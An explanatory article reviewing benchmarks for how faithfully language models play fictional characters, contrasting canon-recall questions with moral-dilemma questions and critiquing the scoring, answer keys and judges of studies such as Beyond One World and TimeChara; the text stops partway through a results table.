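# Testing how faithfully language models play fictional characters: questions about canon and questions about moral choices

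## What does it mean for a model to play a fictional character faithfully?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. If a user asks it to answer as Sherlock Holmes, it will usually sound recognisably like him, because the text it learned from included stories, scripts and fan pages about Holmes. Researchers call a model playing a character a role-playing agent. They test how closely it matches the character with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers.

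Many people want language models to play characters. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) cites a May 2025 count of more than 25 million monthly users and over 18 million characters on Character.AI, a service where users create chatbots and talk to them. Users go there for company and emotional support as well as entertainment. Role-playing models can also be used for minor characters in video games and for tutoring software. Not every role comes from fiction, and *CharacterBench* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists Shakespeare, friends and psychologists alongside Mario. Users can compare a chatbot's Batman with more than eighty years of comics, but they can compare a friend they made up only with their own description.

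### How a model gets its part

The simplest way to have a model play a character is to name the character in the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the question. *Beyond One World* (Ngokpol, Kerdthaisong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of superheroes, gives the model little more than the names of the hero and the source work, so everything else about the hero has to come from the model's training.

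A written profile gives the model more information about the character. For *RoleLLM* (2023), Wang, Peng and colleagues had GPT-4 write a description and catchphrases for each of 100 roles, then checked the results by hand. They also tried retrieval, using a search program to find the five exchanges in the character's scripts most relevant to the user's question and add them to the prompt. The system in *Dynamic Context Adaptation for Consistent Role-Playing Agents with Retrieval-Augmented Generations* (2025) splits a document about the character into pieces and checks whether the pieces it retrieves support an inference about the character's beliefs, values or psychological traits.

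Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on text about the character. In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) made a separate copy of a small open model for each of nine figures, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Lord Voldemort. They took a profile of each figure, mostly from Wikipedia, had GPT-3.5 expand it into 1,400 to 2,200 scenes with dialogue and private thoughts, and trained the copy on those scenes. According to Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, many recent studies use prompting instead, because a fine-tuned model depends on its particular training data and generalizes poorly to other roles.

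How to interpret a score depends on what the prompt contains. If the prompt gives only the character's name, a wrong answer may mean that the model never learned the fact. If the prompt includes a profile that states the fact, the same wrong answer means that the model failed to use the information it was given.

### What there is to be faithful to

Style of speech is the easiest thing to notice. One item in *RoleLLM* asks Hannibal Lecter, the cannibal psychiatrist, for the length of a list containing an apple, a banana and a cherry. The reply begins "Three, my dear" and goes on to compliment the selection. It captures his voice rather well, but someone could write it without knowing anything that happens to Lecter.

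A model should also know what its character knows and nothing more. A model playing Iron Man, for example, should know that Tony Stark built his first suit while a captive in a cave. Shao and colleagues trained a model to play Beethoven and asked it to write a sorting routine in Python, which the first version did. After further training that included fewer than a hundred scenes in which the character is confused by questions beyond his knowledge, the model responded as if it did not understand the request.

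Personality, in the psychologist's sense, is a set of stable tendencies, such as being sociable or reserved, orderly or careless. Values are what the character thinks is important, and in what order. Decisions are what the character does when two important things conflict. The three are easy to confuse, but personality leaves a lot open, since a reserved and orderly man might be a detective or a poisoner. Values narrow the possibilities, but knowing that someone values both loyalty and honesty doesn't tell us what he will do when a friend asks him to lie.

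Researchers divide role-playing ability in different ways. The survey *From Persona to Personalization* (2024) separates skills that any role requires, such as fluent and engaged conversation, from fidelity to a particular character. *Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models* (El Boudouri, Nuninger and colleagues, 2025) gives separate scores for decision-making, moral alignment, emotional understanding and consistency with the role.

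*CharacterBench* gives a model high marks for morality when it behaves well, even if the character's profile includes toxic traits. A high morality mark for playing a villain therefore means the model was unfaithful to the character, though a company may have excellent reasons to want that in a product.

### Two questions for Batman

The canon is the set of works, and the facts in them, that a test counts as true of a character. A version is the character as portrayed in one continuity, such as the Batman of a film series as opposed to the Batman of the comics.

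A canon-recall question asks what happened to a character or what the character knows. One example is "How did Batman's parents die?" A mugger murdered them in front of their young son, Bruce Wayne, who grew up to be Batman. The scene first appeared in *Detective Comics* #33, in November 1939, and later writers have retold it many times, so anyone with the right comic can check the answer.

"Would Batman kill one murderer to save many people?" is a dilemma question, one that makes the character choose between options that are each morally objectionable in some way. Ngokpol and colleagues use Batman's refusal to kill as their standard example of a moral code in conflict with a good outcome. If the question describes a murderer, a bomb and a crowd that appear in no Batman story, the answer can't be looked up, and a reader has to argue from what the stories do show. Batman refuses to kill, even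 where killing would be expedient, and he has devoted his life to protecting the innocent. So he would probably look for a way to stop the murderer without killing him, and if the question rules that out, he would probably still refuse to kill. Two well-informed readers could disagree about either conclusion, and a writer could publish a story in which Batman makes the opposite choice without contradicting any recorded fact.

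The distinction between recall questions and dilemmas is useful, but it isn't always sharp. The answer to a recall question can depend on the version of the story. The killer of Batman's parents is unnamed in 1939 and becomes Joe Chill in a 1948 story. In stories from 1956 onward, a gangster named Lew Moxon hired Chill. "Was it a robbery?" therefore has no answer unless the version is specified. Batman's rule against killing is so famous that a model could repeat it without weighing anything, and a dilemma that can be answered this way tests only recall. To test inference, a dilemma has to set the rule against something else Batman cares about, in circumstances that the rule as usually stated does not settle.

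### Formats, keys and scores

Both kinds of question can be multiple-choice or free-text. A multiple-choice question offers fixed options, as in "Who killed Bruce Wayne's parents: a mugger, a butler, a policeman or a rival businessman?" A free-text question, such as "Tell me about the night your parents died," leaves the model to compose its own reply. Zhou and colleagues object that multiple choice makes role-play too simple, since a real conversation supplies no options. They also point out that most free-text replies reveal very little about the character. If a user remarks that the character must have sacrificed a lot, and the character replies that it was all worth it, a scorer learns one opinion and nothing about memory or knowledge. They therefore aim each question at one trait, for example by asking a character from seventeenth-century England about computers.

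The answer key is the option or written answer that the benchmark counts as correct, such as "a mugger" for the recall question or "refuses to kill" for the dilemma. The first answer comes from a comic book, whereas the second is somebody's interpretation of Batman. "Correct" does not mean morally right in either case. In *HEART-Bench* (2026), a recent test of decisions, the correct choice is the one that fits the character, whether or not people ought to act that way.

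To score multiple-choice answers, researchers only need to compare them with the answer key. For free text, they often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answer. For example, GPT-3.5 grades the reply that a model playing Beethoven gives about his father on a seven-point scale. LLM judges are cheap and quick, but how much to trust their grades is a separate question.

Raw percentages mislead when items differ in their number of options. A model that guesses blindly gets 25% right with four options and 50% with two. The chance-corrected score removes this advantage. If *p* is the share of correct answers and *k* the number of options, then

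score = (*p* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

With this correction, guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. A model that gets 70% right on both kinds of item scores (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60 with four options and (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40 with two. This difference matters for *Beyond One World*, which has four options for recall and two for dilemmas. Results below chance are negative, so 40% on two-option items gives −0.20. The correction doesn't fix errors in the answer key.

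Leakage is harder to correct for. It occurs when a model recalls an answer from its training text on a question meant to test reasoning. For example, a model might pick the heroine's choice because it was trained on a plot summary. Such recall spoils the test for dilemma questions, but not for canon-recall questions, which are meant to measure it.

Peng and Chen tried to measure how much models rely on a character's famous name. They replaced the name with a blank label throughout the prompt, kept the rest of the profile, and compared the answers. One of their two benchmarks was CharacterEval, a Chinese test from 2024 with 77 characters from novels and scripts, which scores replies from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's average score for consistency with the character fell from 2.88 to 2.79, Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 3.25 to 3.23, and Llama 3.1 405B's did not fall. Of these drops, only GPT-4o's was statistically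 significant. On the other benchmark, an LLM judge preferred the answers given under the real name more often than the anonymous ones.

These effects are modest, and Peng and Chen infer a lot from them when they conclude that names hide a model's true ability. However, their profiles were only weakly anonymised. In their own example, the profile of an anonymous character still mentions his friends Ron and Hermione, which should be enough for a model to recognise Harry Potter. So a small drop might mean that the profile held everything the model needed, or that removing the name did little to hide the character's identity.

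### From voices to choices

The early benchmarks tested models such as GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 7B, which later systems have far surpassed, so the scores don't show what a current model can do. The benchmarks' methods have lasted better. In 2023, Shao and colleagues interviewed their nine figures with 1,307 questions and had GPT-3.5 rate the replies for memory, values, personality, stability and the avoidance of knowledge that the character should not have. The fine-tuned models beat other models of the same size on everything except values. The researchers suspected that their models' shorter answers had lowered that score. This is plausible, and if they are right, the values score partly measured length.

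*RoleLLM*, from the same month, focused on style and role knowledge. Its main automatic measure was Rouge-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had written the reference answers, so a high score meant that an answer resembled a GPT model's portrayal of the role. Expert annotators reviewed a sample of these reference answers and judged that 77% correctly conveyed the role's style, personality and knowledge, which is respectable for training data but rather low for answers used as a scoring standard.

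*InCharacter* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether role-playing agents show their characters' personalities. Earlier researchers had given agents questionnaires with fixed answers to choose from, but the agents' choices often clashed with how they otherwise talked. An agent might strongly disagree that it values art and then speak warmly of art in conversation. So *InCharacter* turned each questionnaire item into an open question, and a second model converted the replies into personality scores. The test covered 32 characters and 14 psychological scales. The best agents agreed with human labels 80.7% of the time, excluding traits on which the labels were inconclusive. Novels don't give characters scores for traits such as openness, so the labels had to rely on readers' perceptions. They came from fan votes and from annotators who knew the characters. The annotators' agreement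 with one another, corrected for chance, averaged about 0.61.

Later benchmarks were broader. According to Wang, Chen and Xiao, CharacterEval uses thirteen measures, from conversational ability to personality, and a scoring model trained on human ratings. *CharacterBench* followed at the end of 2024 with 3,956 characters, 22,859 human-scored samples, eleven dimensions and its own trained judge. Neither was designed to test what a character would choose when every option requires giving something up.

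That question became prominent with LifeChoice, a 2024 collection of decisions that characters make in novels. Later work includes *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), which sorts characters into four moral levels, from paragons to villains, to test whether models can portray the whole range, and *HEART-Bench*, which uses synthetic characters instead of ones from published fiction. The synthetic characters have first-person memories but no names, so a model cannot rely on a plot summary and has to work out the decision from the memories.

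## How does one benchmark test both recall and moral choice?

*Beyond One World*, which Ngokpol and colleagues published in October 2025, tests seven models on both canon-recall questions and dilemmas about the same superheroes. It is therefore well suited to checking whether a model that remembers a character's history also makes the character's choices. The results don't settle the question, partly because seven models are few and partly because the researchers never explain how they determined the correct answers to the dilemmas.

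### Thirty heroes, ninety versions

Ngokpol and colleagues chose three versions each of 30 Marvel and DC superheroes, 90 versions in all.

Childhood, pre-hero and hero are phases within each version's story, although the paper at one point describes the three versions as those phases of a single life. The benchmark has 270 questions about childhood, three for each of 90 versions, so every version must have its own childhood. Each version also has three questions about the time when the hero gains powers or takes the first steps towards heroism, and about nine about the hero's established career, which brings the benchmark's total to 1,346 questions. The prompt doesn't tell the model what age to play, so the phases sort the questions by subject. They don't test point-in-time role-play, in which a model plays the character at a stated moment with only the knowledge and values the character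 had then.

For each recall question, annotators who knew the characters filled in a form with the time, place and content of an important event. They then wrote a question about the event, along with the correct answer. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the three wrong answers, and the annotators approved the finished item. The wrong answers largely determine how hard such a question is. A model with only vague information about Iron Man can rule out three implausible answers, but if a wrong answer is true of another version of Iron Man, the model has to distinguish that version from the one it is playing. Ngokpol and colleagues don't mention drawing any wrong answers from other versions of the characters.

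Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote the 1,080 dilemmas. Each version of a hero has three dilemmas for each of four types of conflict:

- "Save one vs. save the greater good" usually makes the hero choose between someone dear and a larger number of people. The researchers' example is Iron Man, who gives his own life in *Avengers: Endgame*.
- "Hero or villain" offers the hero something desirable by morally questionable means. The model case is Anakin Skywalker, who becomes Darth Vader in *Star Wars*.
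- "Duty vs. personal desire" sets the hero's responsibilities against a relationship, an ambition or the hero's own well-being, as in Spider-Man's double life.
- "Ends justify the means vs. moral code" makes the hero keep a principle at the price of a worse outcome, or break it. This is where Batman's refusal to kill comes in.

The researchers gave Claude the hero, the source work and the type of conflict, and asked for a situation in three sentences, two choices, and one consequence for each choice. They also told Claude that the second and third dilemmas of a type should not resemble the earlier ones. They then filtered the results by hand for clear language and fidelity to canon.

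In a made-up example, Spider-Man is on his way to his aunt's hospital bed when he hears of a robbery across town. If he goes on to the hospital (choice A), the robbers escape with a dangerous weapon. If he stops them (choice B), his aunt goes into surgery alone. The model reads both choices and their consequences before it answers. This makes the item tidy, but it removes an uncertainty that matters in the stories, where Peter Parker rarely knows how either choice will turn out.

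The test prompt contains only the question, the names of the hero and the source work, and an instruction to act and think as the hero.

### What the seven models scored

The seven models came from four companies, and newer models have since replaced them all. The table gives accuracy when the models were not asked to reason first, along with the chance-corrected score.

| Model | Recall accuracy | Recall, corrected | Dilemma accuracy | Dilemma, corrected |
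|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.704 | 0.61 | 0.660 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 0.663 | 0.55 | 0.474 | −0.05 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.652 | 0.54 | 0.715 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.638 | 0.52 | 0.596 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.637 | 0.52 | 0.571 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.626 | 0.50 | 0.696 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.615 | 0.49 | 0.563 | 0.13 |

R1 has the highest raw score on dilemmas, 0.715, which is slightly above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.704 on recall. After correction for the number of options, R1's score falls to 0.43 and Sonnet's to 0.61, and the lowest recall score in the table is higher than the highest dilemma score.

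Choosing as a character may be harder than remembering the character's past, but a faulty answer key would produce the same pattern of scores. Suppose the key is arbitrary for a share *e* of the dilemmas, so that even a reader who understands the hero perfectly agrees with it on only half of those. That reader's accuracy is 1 − *e*/2, and the chance-corrected score is 1 − *e*. If three dilemmas in ten are like this, nobody can expect a chance-corrected score above 0.70. Ngokpol and colleagues don't report how often well-informed readers agree with the key, so we can't tell how far R1 is from the practical maximum.

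Do the models that remember best also choose best? The usual way to check is a rank correlation. Rank the *n* models on each task, take the difference *d* between each model's two ranks, and compute

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

A value of 1 means that both tasks rank the models in the same order, and −1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Here the squared differences add up to 50, so ρ = 1 − 300/336, or about 0.11, which is close to no relation.

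Seven models are too few to show much, however. ρ would have to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the conventional 5% level. Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking, second on recall and last on dilemmas, contributes 25 of the 50 in the sum of squared rank differences. Without it, ρ for the other six is 0.54. Some of the ranks also depend on tiny differences. Gemini 2.0 Flash is ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on recall by about one question in 1,346. The data are compatible with no relation between recall and choice, and also with a fairly close one.

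Dilemma scores vary by type of conflict. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy is about 64% on "hero or villain" and on "duty vs. personal desire", 63% on "ends justify the means vs. moral code", and 53% on "save one vs. save the greater good". With 270 items of each type, a model needs about 56% to be clearly better than a coin toss, and only R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reach that on the last type. One possible reason is that superhero stories so often let the hero refuse the choice and save everybody, which neither option allows.

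### An answer key of unknown origin

Computing accuracy on dilemmas requires deciding which choice is correct. For the recall questions, the annotators wrote the correct answers. For the dilemmas, Claude was instructed to provide "two valid but conflicting options" and their two consequences, but was not asked which option the hero would take. The human experts' form has fields for the hero, time, place, circumstances and type of dilemma, but no field for an answer.

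This gap is serious. If the experts marked the choices later, the key is an informed reading of the character, and it would help to know how many experts marked each item and how often they agreed. If a model marked them, the test measures agreement with that model's interpretation of the hero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote the dilemmas, agreed with the key 57% of the time. This is weak evidence that the key doesn't simply record that model's own choices, since the agreement should then have been higher.

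The released data may eventually help. In November 2025, the researchers' group, Character-lab, listed no public datasets on its page on the sharing site Hugging Face. A January 2026 copy of the site's page for Ngokpol and colleagues' paper lists three datasets that cite the paper. But even a complete list of correct answers wouldn't show who chose them or why.

The choice of heroes also limits what the dilemmas can test. Ngokpol and colleagues kept only characters with well-documented histories and consistently "pure-hearted intentions". To avoid ambiguity about the role, they left out anti-heroes and stories in which one of their heroes turns villain. This is sensible for recall questions, but it means that a model can often do well on the dilemmas by choosing whatever a generic good person would choose. The problem is most obvious for "hero or villain". Anakin Skywalker is a good example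 of that conflict because he becomes a villain, but the selection rules exclude characters like him. *Too Good to be Bad*, by contrast, includes villains, so it can show when a model defaults to virtuous choices.

### Reasoning first, and crossing versions

Ngokpol and colleagues also changed the test in two ways. In one experiment, they used chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In another, they tested across heroes who share a name but come from different continuities. The next table shows how much accuracy changed from the first table in each case.

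| Model | Recall, chain of thought | Recall, across versions | Dilemmas, across versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.053 | −0.054 | +0.029 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | −0.275 | −0.240 | −0.035 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.106 | −0.033 | −0.091 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.001 | −0.187 | −0.043 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.017 | −0.046 | +0.029 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.020 | −0.041 | −0.062 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −0.113 | −0.023 | −0.005 |

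Chain of thought improved recall accuracy in only one of seven models, GPT-4o mini, which gained two points. Ngokpol and colleagues conclude that it makes weaker models more coherent and can make stronger ones less accurate. The claim about stronger models is fair. The claim about weaker ones rests on GPT-4o mini, but the judge's score for that model's thinking fell from 3.06 to 2.65. DeepSeek V3, the weakest model on recall, lost eleven points of accuracy. The dilemma results include a second set of runs labelled only "cc", which are probably the chain-of-thought runs. If so, reasoning made little difference there, with changes of less than three points in either direction.

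The researchers suggest that thinking makes a model worse at remembering because the extra text gives it more opportunity to invent things that aren't in the canon. Another possible explanation is that they limited every model's output to 1,024 tokens, or perhaps 750 English words. A model that reasons at length could run out of space before stating its answer, and the scorer would then count the reply as wrong.

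Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking is the model most likely to have had its replies cut off, since Google built it to reason before replying. On dilemmas its accuracy was 0.474, but its precision, roughly the share of its stated choices that matched the key, was 0.593. If a fifth of its replies contained no readable choice, they would lower accuracy without affecting precision, and 0.593 × 0.8 is 0.474. In that case, Gemini did moderately well whenever it finished, and its low accuracy was mostly due to the settings. Its result does more than any other model's to pull the rank correlation towards zero.

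The output limit remains a possible explanation, but other figures fit it less well. R1 also reasons at length, yet it came first on dilemmas under the same limit, with hardly any gap between accuracy and precision. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a gap almost as large as Gemini's, and nothing suggests that it ran in a reasoning mode. An answer key with many more As than Bs, or the reverse, could also push precision above accuracy. A count of unfinished replies would settle the question, but the paper doesn't give one.

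Feng, Dou and Kong (2025) had already studied the question on a larger scale in *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*. They tested 24 models on six role-playing benchmarks and ran 17 of the models with and without chain of thought. Reasoning tended to lower scores on four of the benchmarks and raise them on two.

One benchmark has 445 multiple-choice questions about why fictional characters act as they do, the closest in the collection to a dilemma. Of the 17 models, 16 did worse on these questions with chain of thought. Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, fell from 65.6% to 42.3%. But on English questions about what a character knows, nine models improved with chain of thought and eight got worse. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 77% to 95%, and GPT-4 Turbo fell from 83% to 46%.

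Feng and colleagues examined cases in which reasoning had hurt one small model and proposed two explanations. They suggest that having to reason while playing a part distracts the model from the part, and that its language becomes formal and orderly. The change of style would matter in a conversation, but it can't explain a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, where only the chosen option counts. The fall from 83% to 46% is also so steep that one would want to rule out unreadable answers before blaming distraction.

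They also conclude, too sweepingly, that reasoning models, which developers train to think before answering, are unsuitable for role-play. DeepSeek R1 got only 47% on the English character-knowledge questions, but a version of Llama 70B trained on R1's reasoning got 97%, and R1 has the best dilemma score in *Beyond One World*. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that ordinary reasoning doesn't reliably help a model play a character and that its effect depends heavily on the model and the task.

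One remedy, which Feng and colleagues themselves propose, is to teach models to reason as the character. For example, a model playing a historical figure should think with the knowledge and prejudices of that figure's time. *Character-R1* (2026) describes one attempt using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. *CRPO* (2026) names six such systems that model a character's internal thoughts and calls their success preliminary.

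The experiment across versions is harder to interpret. Ngokpol and colleagues report substantially lower accuracy there and conclude that models confuse one version of a hero with another. Every model lost accuracy on recall, but only the two Gemini models lost a lot, at 19 and 24 points. The other five lost between two and five points. On dilemmas, the average loss was under three points, and both Claude models improved.

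It is also unclear what a good score would mean. The few lines describing the procedure don't specify whose answer counts as correct. Suppose the prompt names the Iron Man of the films but the question comes from the comics. A model that stays faithful to the film version might then give an answer that is scored as wrong against the comics, and a fall in accuracy would be a sign of success. A dilemma written for one Batman, by contrast, will often have the same answer for another, because he refuses to kill in most of his versions. Steady scores on dilemmas would then show that the heroes' values are similar across continuities, and a model could get them without keeping the continuities apart.

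### Marks for thinking and acting

Accuracy depends only on which option a model picks. To assess the rest of the reply, Ngokpol and colleagues had GPT-4o mini split it into "thinking", the character's inner deliberation, and "acting", which covers decisions, behaviour and physical appearance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then scored each part from 0 to 5.

The judge gets a few lines of instructions to assess whether the thinking looks like the character's and whether the response matches how the character would act. The instructions include the character's name, the source work and five attributes: age, powers, race (meaning species or lineage), Myers-Briggs personality type and Enneagram type (one of nine personality types). Both personality types come from a website where fans propose them. The profile for Thor in the Marvel films gives his age as around 1,500 years.

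The judge's instructions don't describe what Thor believes he owes to anyone. They also omit the question, the correct answer, and any explanation of what distinguishes a 2 from a 4. The judge can use its existing knowledge of Thor to assess whether a passage sounds like him, but it has little basis for deciding whether he made the right choice.

The marks on the dilemmas are roughly what one would expect from that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave itself the highest marks, 3.89 for acting and 4.07 for thinking, although it agreed with the key on only 57.1% of the dilemmas and came fifth in accuracy. R1 came first in accuracy but had the lowest mark for thinking, 2.41. Across the seven models, the rank correlation with accuracy is about −0.04 for acting and −0.75 for thinking, so the models with the best marks for thinking tended to agree with the key least. Seven models are too few to support firm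 conclusions about these correlations, but the marks clearly can't stand in for accuracy.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet thus wrote the dilemmas, was one of the models tested and was the only judge. It may have favoured its own way of writing, and the other Claude model's second place for acting hints at this. Or it may write better superhero dialogue than the other models. Separating the two explanations would require a judge from another company or human marks for a sample of the replies, and Ngokpol and colleagues report neither. R1's poor mark may also have a technical cause. DeepSeek's service returns R1's reasoning separately from its reply, and the researchers don't say which text they scored.

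The paper infers from the marks that models often excel at thinking or acting but rarely at both. This holds for the recall questions, where Gemini 2.0 Flash leads in thinking and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in acting, but on the dilemmas Claude 3.7 Sonnet leads in both. The results also seem to contain a copying error, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two recall marks with chain of thought, 3.652 and 3.025, are identical to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's marks without it. The accuracy figures for the dilemmas look sounder, because each model's average across the four conflict types matches its overall figure.

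Later researchers have given judges more guidance. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) includes a checklist that covers whether the reasoning considers the relevant facts and reflects the character's worldview. The planned action must also be what this character would do, rather than what a perfectly rational or morally ideal one would. These are the right criteria, but a judge still has to know the character well to apply them.

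*Beyond One World* has one more measure, Think-Act Matching, which is supposed to show whether a character's reasoning agrees with the character's behaviour. It uses an embedding model, a program that turns a passage into a long list of numbers, or vector, in such a way that passages with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. If *u* is the vector for a piece of thinking and *v* the vector for a piece of acting, their cosine similarity is

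cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers compute this for every pair of thinking and acting passages in a reply and keep the highest value. They treat it as a stand-in for how trustworthy the reply is.

Cosine similarity can show that a character's thought and act concern the same subject, but it doesn't capture the logic or motive that makes one a reason for the other. Suppose Batman thinks, "If I kill the Joker I betray everything I stand for, so I must not kill him," and then kills the Joker. The two passages will probably have high similarity because both are about Batman killing the Joker, even though his reasoning forbids the act. Now suppose he thinks about the night his parents died and then lowers the weapon. The memory explains the act, but the passages have few ideas in common and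 will probably score lower.

Keeping only the highest value makes this worse. A long reply has more pairs, so it is more likely to contain one close match, which can hide any number of contradictions elsewhere in the reply.

The results give no reason to think that the similarity measure tracks good role-play. On dilemmas, R1 has the lowest similarity of the seven models, 0.292, and the highest accuracy. When R1 used chain of thought on the recall questions, its similarity rose from 0.296 to 0.371 while its accuracy fell by more than ten points. Ngokpol and colleagues take the rise as a sign that reasoning can make a role-played response more trustworthy even without making it more correct. A simpler explanation is that R1 wrote more about the subject before it answered. A better test would show a reader only the reasoning and check whether the reader could predict what the hero did next.

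## What do questions about a character's history measure?

Knowing the stories well is enough to answer every recall question in *Beyond One World*, but not to play a character in conversation. Near the start of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*, Harry and his friend Ron miss the school train and fly to Hogwarts in an enchanted car. Suppose a model plays their friend Hermione a few weeks later, and a user asks about the flight. Hermione was on the train, so the model needs to describe the flight as something she has heard about, not something she remembers. It also has to withhold whatever she doesn't know yet, such as the attacks on pupils later that year.

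Shao and colleagues used the term "character hallucination" for a model showing knowledge that doesn't fit the character's identity or time, as when their model playing Beethoven wrote Python code. The term is a little misleading, because a hallucination is usually a false statement presented as fact. If a model playing an eleven-year-old Harry Potter mentions his wife Ginny, the statement is true in the canon, but Harry couldn't know it at that age.

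### Knowing the story

*RoleEval* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested what models know about figures without asking the models to play them. It has 6,000 four-option questions about 300 real and fictional figures, 20 for each. Seventeen of the 20 ask for basic facts, and three require the model to combine facts, for example to put events in order. On the English version, GPT-4 got 76% right for 200 internationally known figures and 61% for 100 figures popular mainly in China. After correction for chance, these scores are 0.68 and 0.48.

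Shen and colleagues selected questions for difficulty, aiming for sets on which GPT-4 scored between 30% and 90% and beat GPT-3.5 by at least 15 points. These scores therefore don't show how much GPT-4 knew in absolute terms. The gap between scores on international figures and on figures popular in China is more informative. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese model Qwen-72B did better than GPT-4 on the figures popular in China, though GPT-4 still led on the international ones. A likely reason is that a model knows best the characters its training text discusses most.

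The leading models now know the basic story of popular works very well. In the half-joking *Introducing and Deprecating WoFBench* (2026), Jeff Kaufman compared three models with two of his children, who are devoted readers of the dragon fantasy series *Wings of Fire*. He asked Claude Opus 4.6 for questions "as hard as possible" and used 17 of them. Out of 17 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 17.0, Claude Opus 4.6 16.8, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro 16.3 and the 11-year-old 14.7. The 10-year-old left early, with 5.9 points out of 6.

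The test had only seventeen questions, and the scoring was informal. Kaufman settled the answers through discussion among the children and follow-up questions to Gemini, and he checked the books only in especially contentious cases. Gemini therefore helped to mark a test on which it got full marks, and a mistake that everybody made would have counted as correct. Claude wrote the questions, so they probably favoured facts that models know. Still, the models could hardly have done this well without knowing the series in detail.

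Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide firmer evidence in *SagaScale*, although their aim was to collect questions that a model could answer only by reading the novel. They started with 103 novels and used a model to generate 11,584 questions from encyclopedia entries and passages of the books. They checked the questions for accuracy and for public interest in the topic. Then, to remove what models already knew, they put the remaining questions to four leading models of 2025 without the books and dropped any that at least one model got right. This last step removed most of the original 11,584 questions, and only 1,124 were left.

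So for more than half of the questions, at least one of the four models could answer from memory, though any single model may not have been able to answer that many. The questions also came from novels with informative encyclopedia entries, which make the plots easy to learn without the book.

Recall is less impressive when a question requires a complete list. *Realize What Matters* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, had to name the victims in *Dracula*. There are thirteen, nine of them aboard the ship *Demeter*. The model failed both from memory and with the entire novel in its prompt. This is one question put to one model, and a single missing name made the answer wrong. But it suggests that a model can know a famous book well and still be unable to combine its facts into a complete answer.

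There is little evidence on obscure works. The lower scores for figures popular mainly in China suggest that models know less about characters who get less attention in the training text, but those figures are famous in their own country and GPT-4 is an old model. A proper test would use published novels that nobody has summarised online, which the selection rule in *SagaScale* excludes. "Close to saturated" therefore fairly describes the leading models' recall of single facts from popular works, but the evidence doesn't support extending it to fiction in general.

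### One scene, five questions

Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *TimeChara*, introduced the term point-in-time role-play and built a benchmark to test it. It has 10,895 items about 14 characters from *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. Each item places a character at a particular moment, such as Hermione at Christmas in her first year, and an interviewer then asks a question. Here is one item, built on the scene with the enchanted car:

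- **Scene:** Harry and Ron can't get through the barrier to the platform at King's Cross station, and Harry suggests waiting by the car.
- **Question:** How did you feel when Harry and Ron took the enchanted car to Hogwarts after the trouble at the barrier?
- **Character and moment:** Harry, at the end of his first year.
- **Type:** Future.
- **Rule for the judge:** Harry must not know about the flight or say anything that reveals it.
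- **Personality:** Selfless and immensely loyal, especially to his friends.
- **Reference answer:** Harry doesn't know what the interviewer is talking about.

By changing the character, the moment or the question, the researchers get four more items out of the same scene:

| Type | Who answers | Question | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past-absence | Hermione, second year, Halloween | How did you feel when they took the car? | She wasn't there, because she was already on the train |
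| Past-presence | Ron, second year, Halloween | How did you feel when they took the car? | He was there and describes it |
| Past-only | Harry, second year, just after the scene | Why did they use the car? | They couldn't get through the barrier |
| Past-only, false premise | Harry, second year, just after the scene | Why did they consider swimming to Hogwarts? | They didn't. They flew |

A "past-only" question tests knowledge of a past event or person, whether or not the character was present. The false-premise questions check whether the model corrects a mistake in the question. Ahn and colleagues are right to restrict these to the past, because first-year Harry doesn't know what happens next year and so can't correct a false claim about it.

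GPT-4 Turbo extracted many of the scenes and wrote the event summaries, the more varied questions and the reference answers. The researchers checked the results by hand and discarded about one event summary in six. The prompt includes the date and an instruction not to mention anything later, so a model that reveals future events has failed to follow an explicit instruction. The prompt also includes a note that a character who was absent from a scene probably doesn't know about it.

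Because judging every reply would have been expensive, Ahn and colleagues tested the leading models of the time on 600 sampled items. GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each reply fitted what the character could know, with the item's rule in front of it, and separately rated the personality from 1 to 7. GPT-4o's results, with percentages for everything except personality, were:

| | Plain prompt | Retrieval of earlier passages | Time and presence checks, with retrieval |
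|---|---|---|---|
| Future | 46.0 | 51.0 | 95.5 |
| Past-absence | 74.0 | 74.0 | 89.0 |
| Past-presence | 90.0 | 92.0 | 86.0 |
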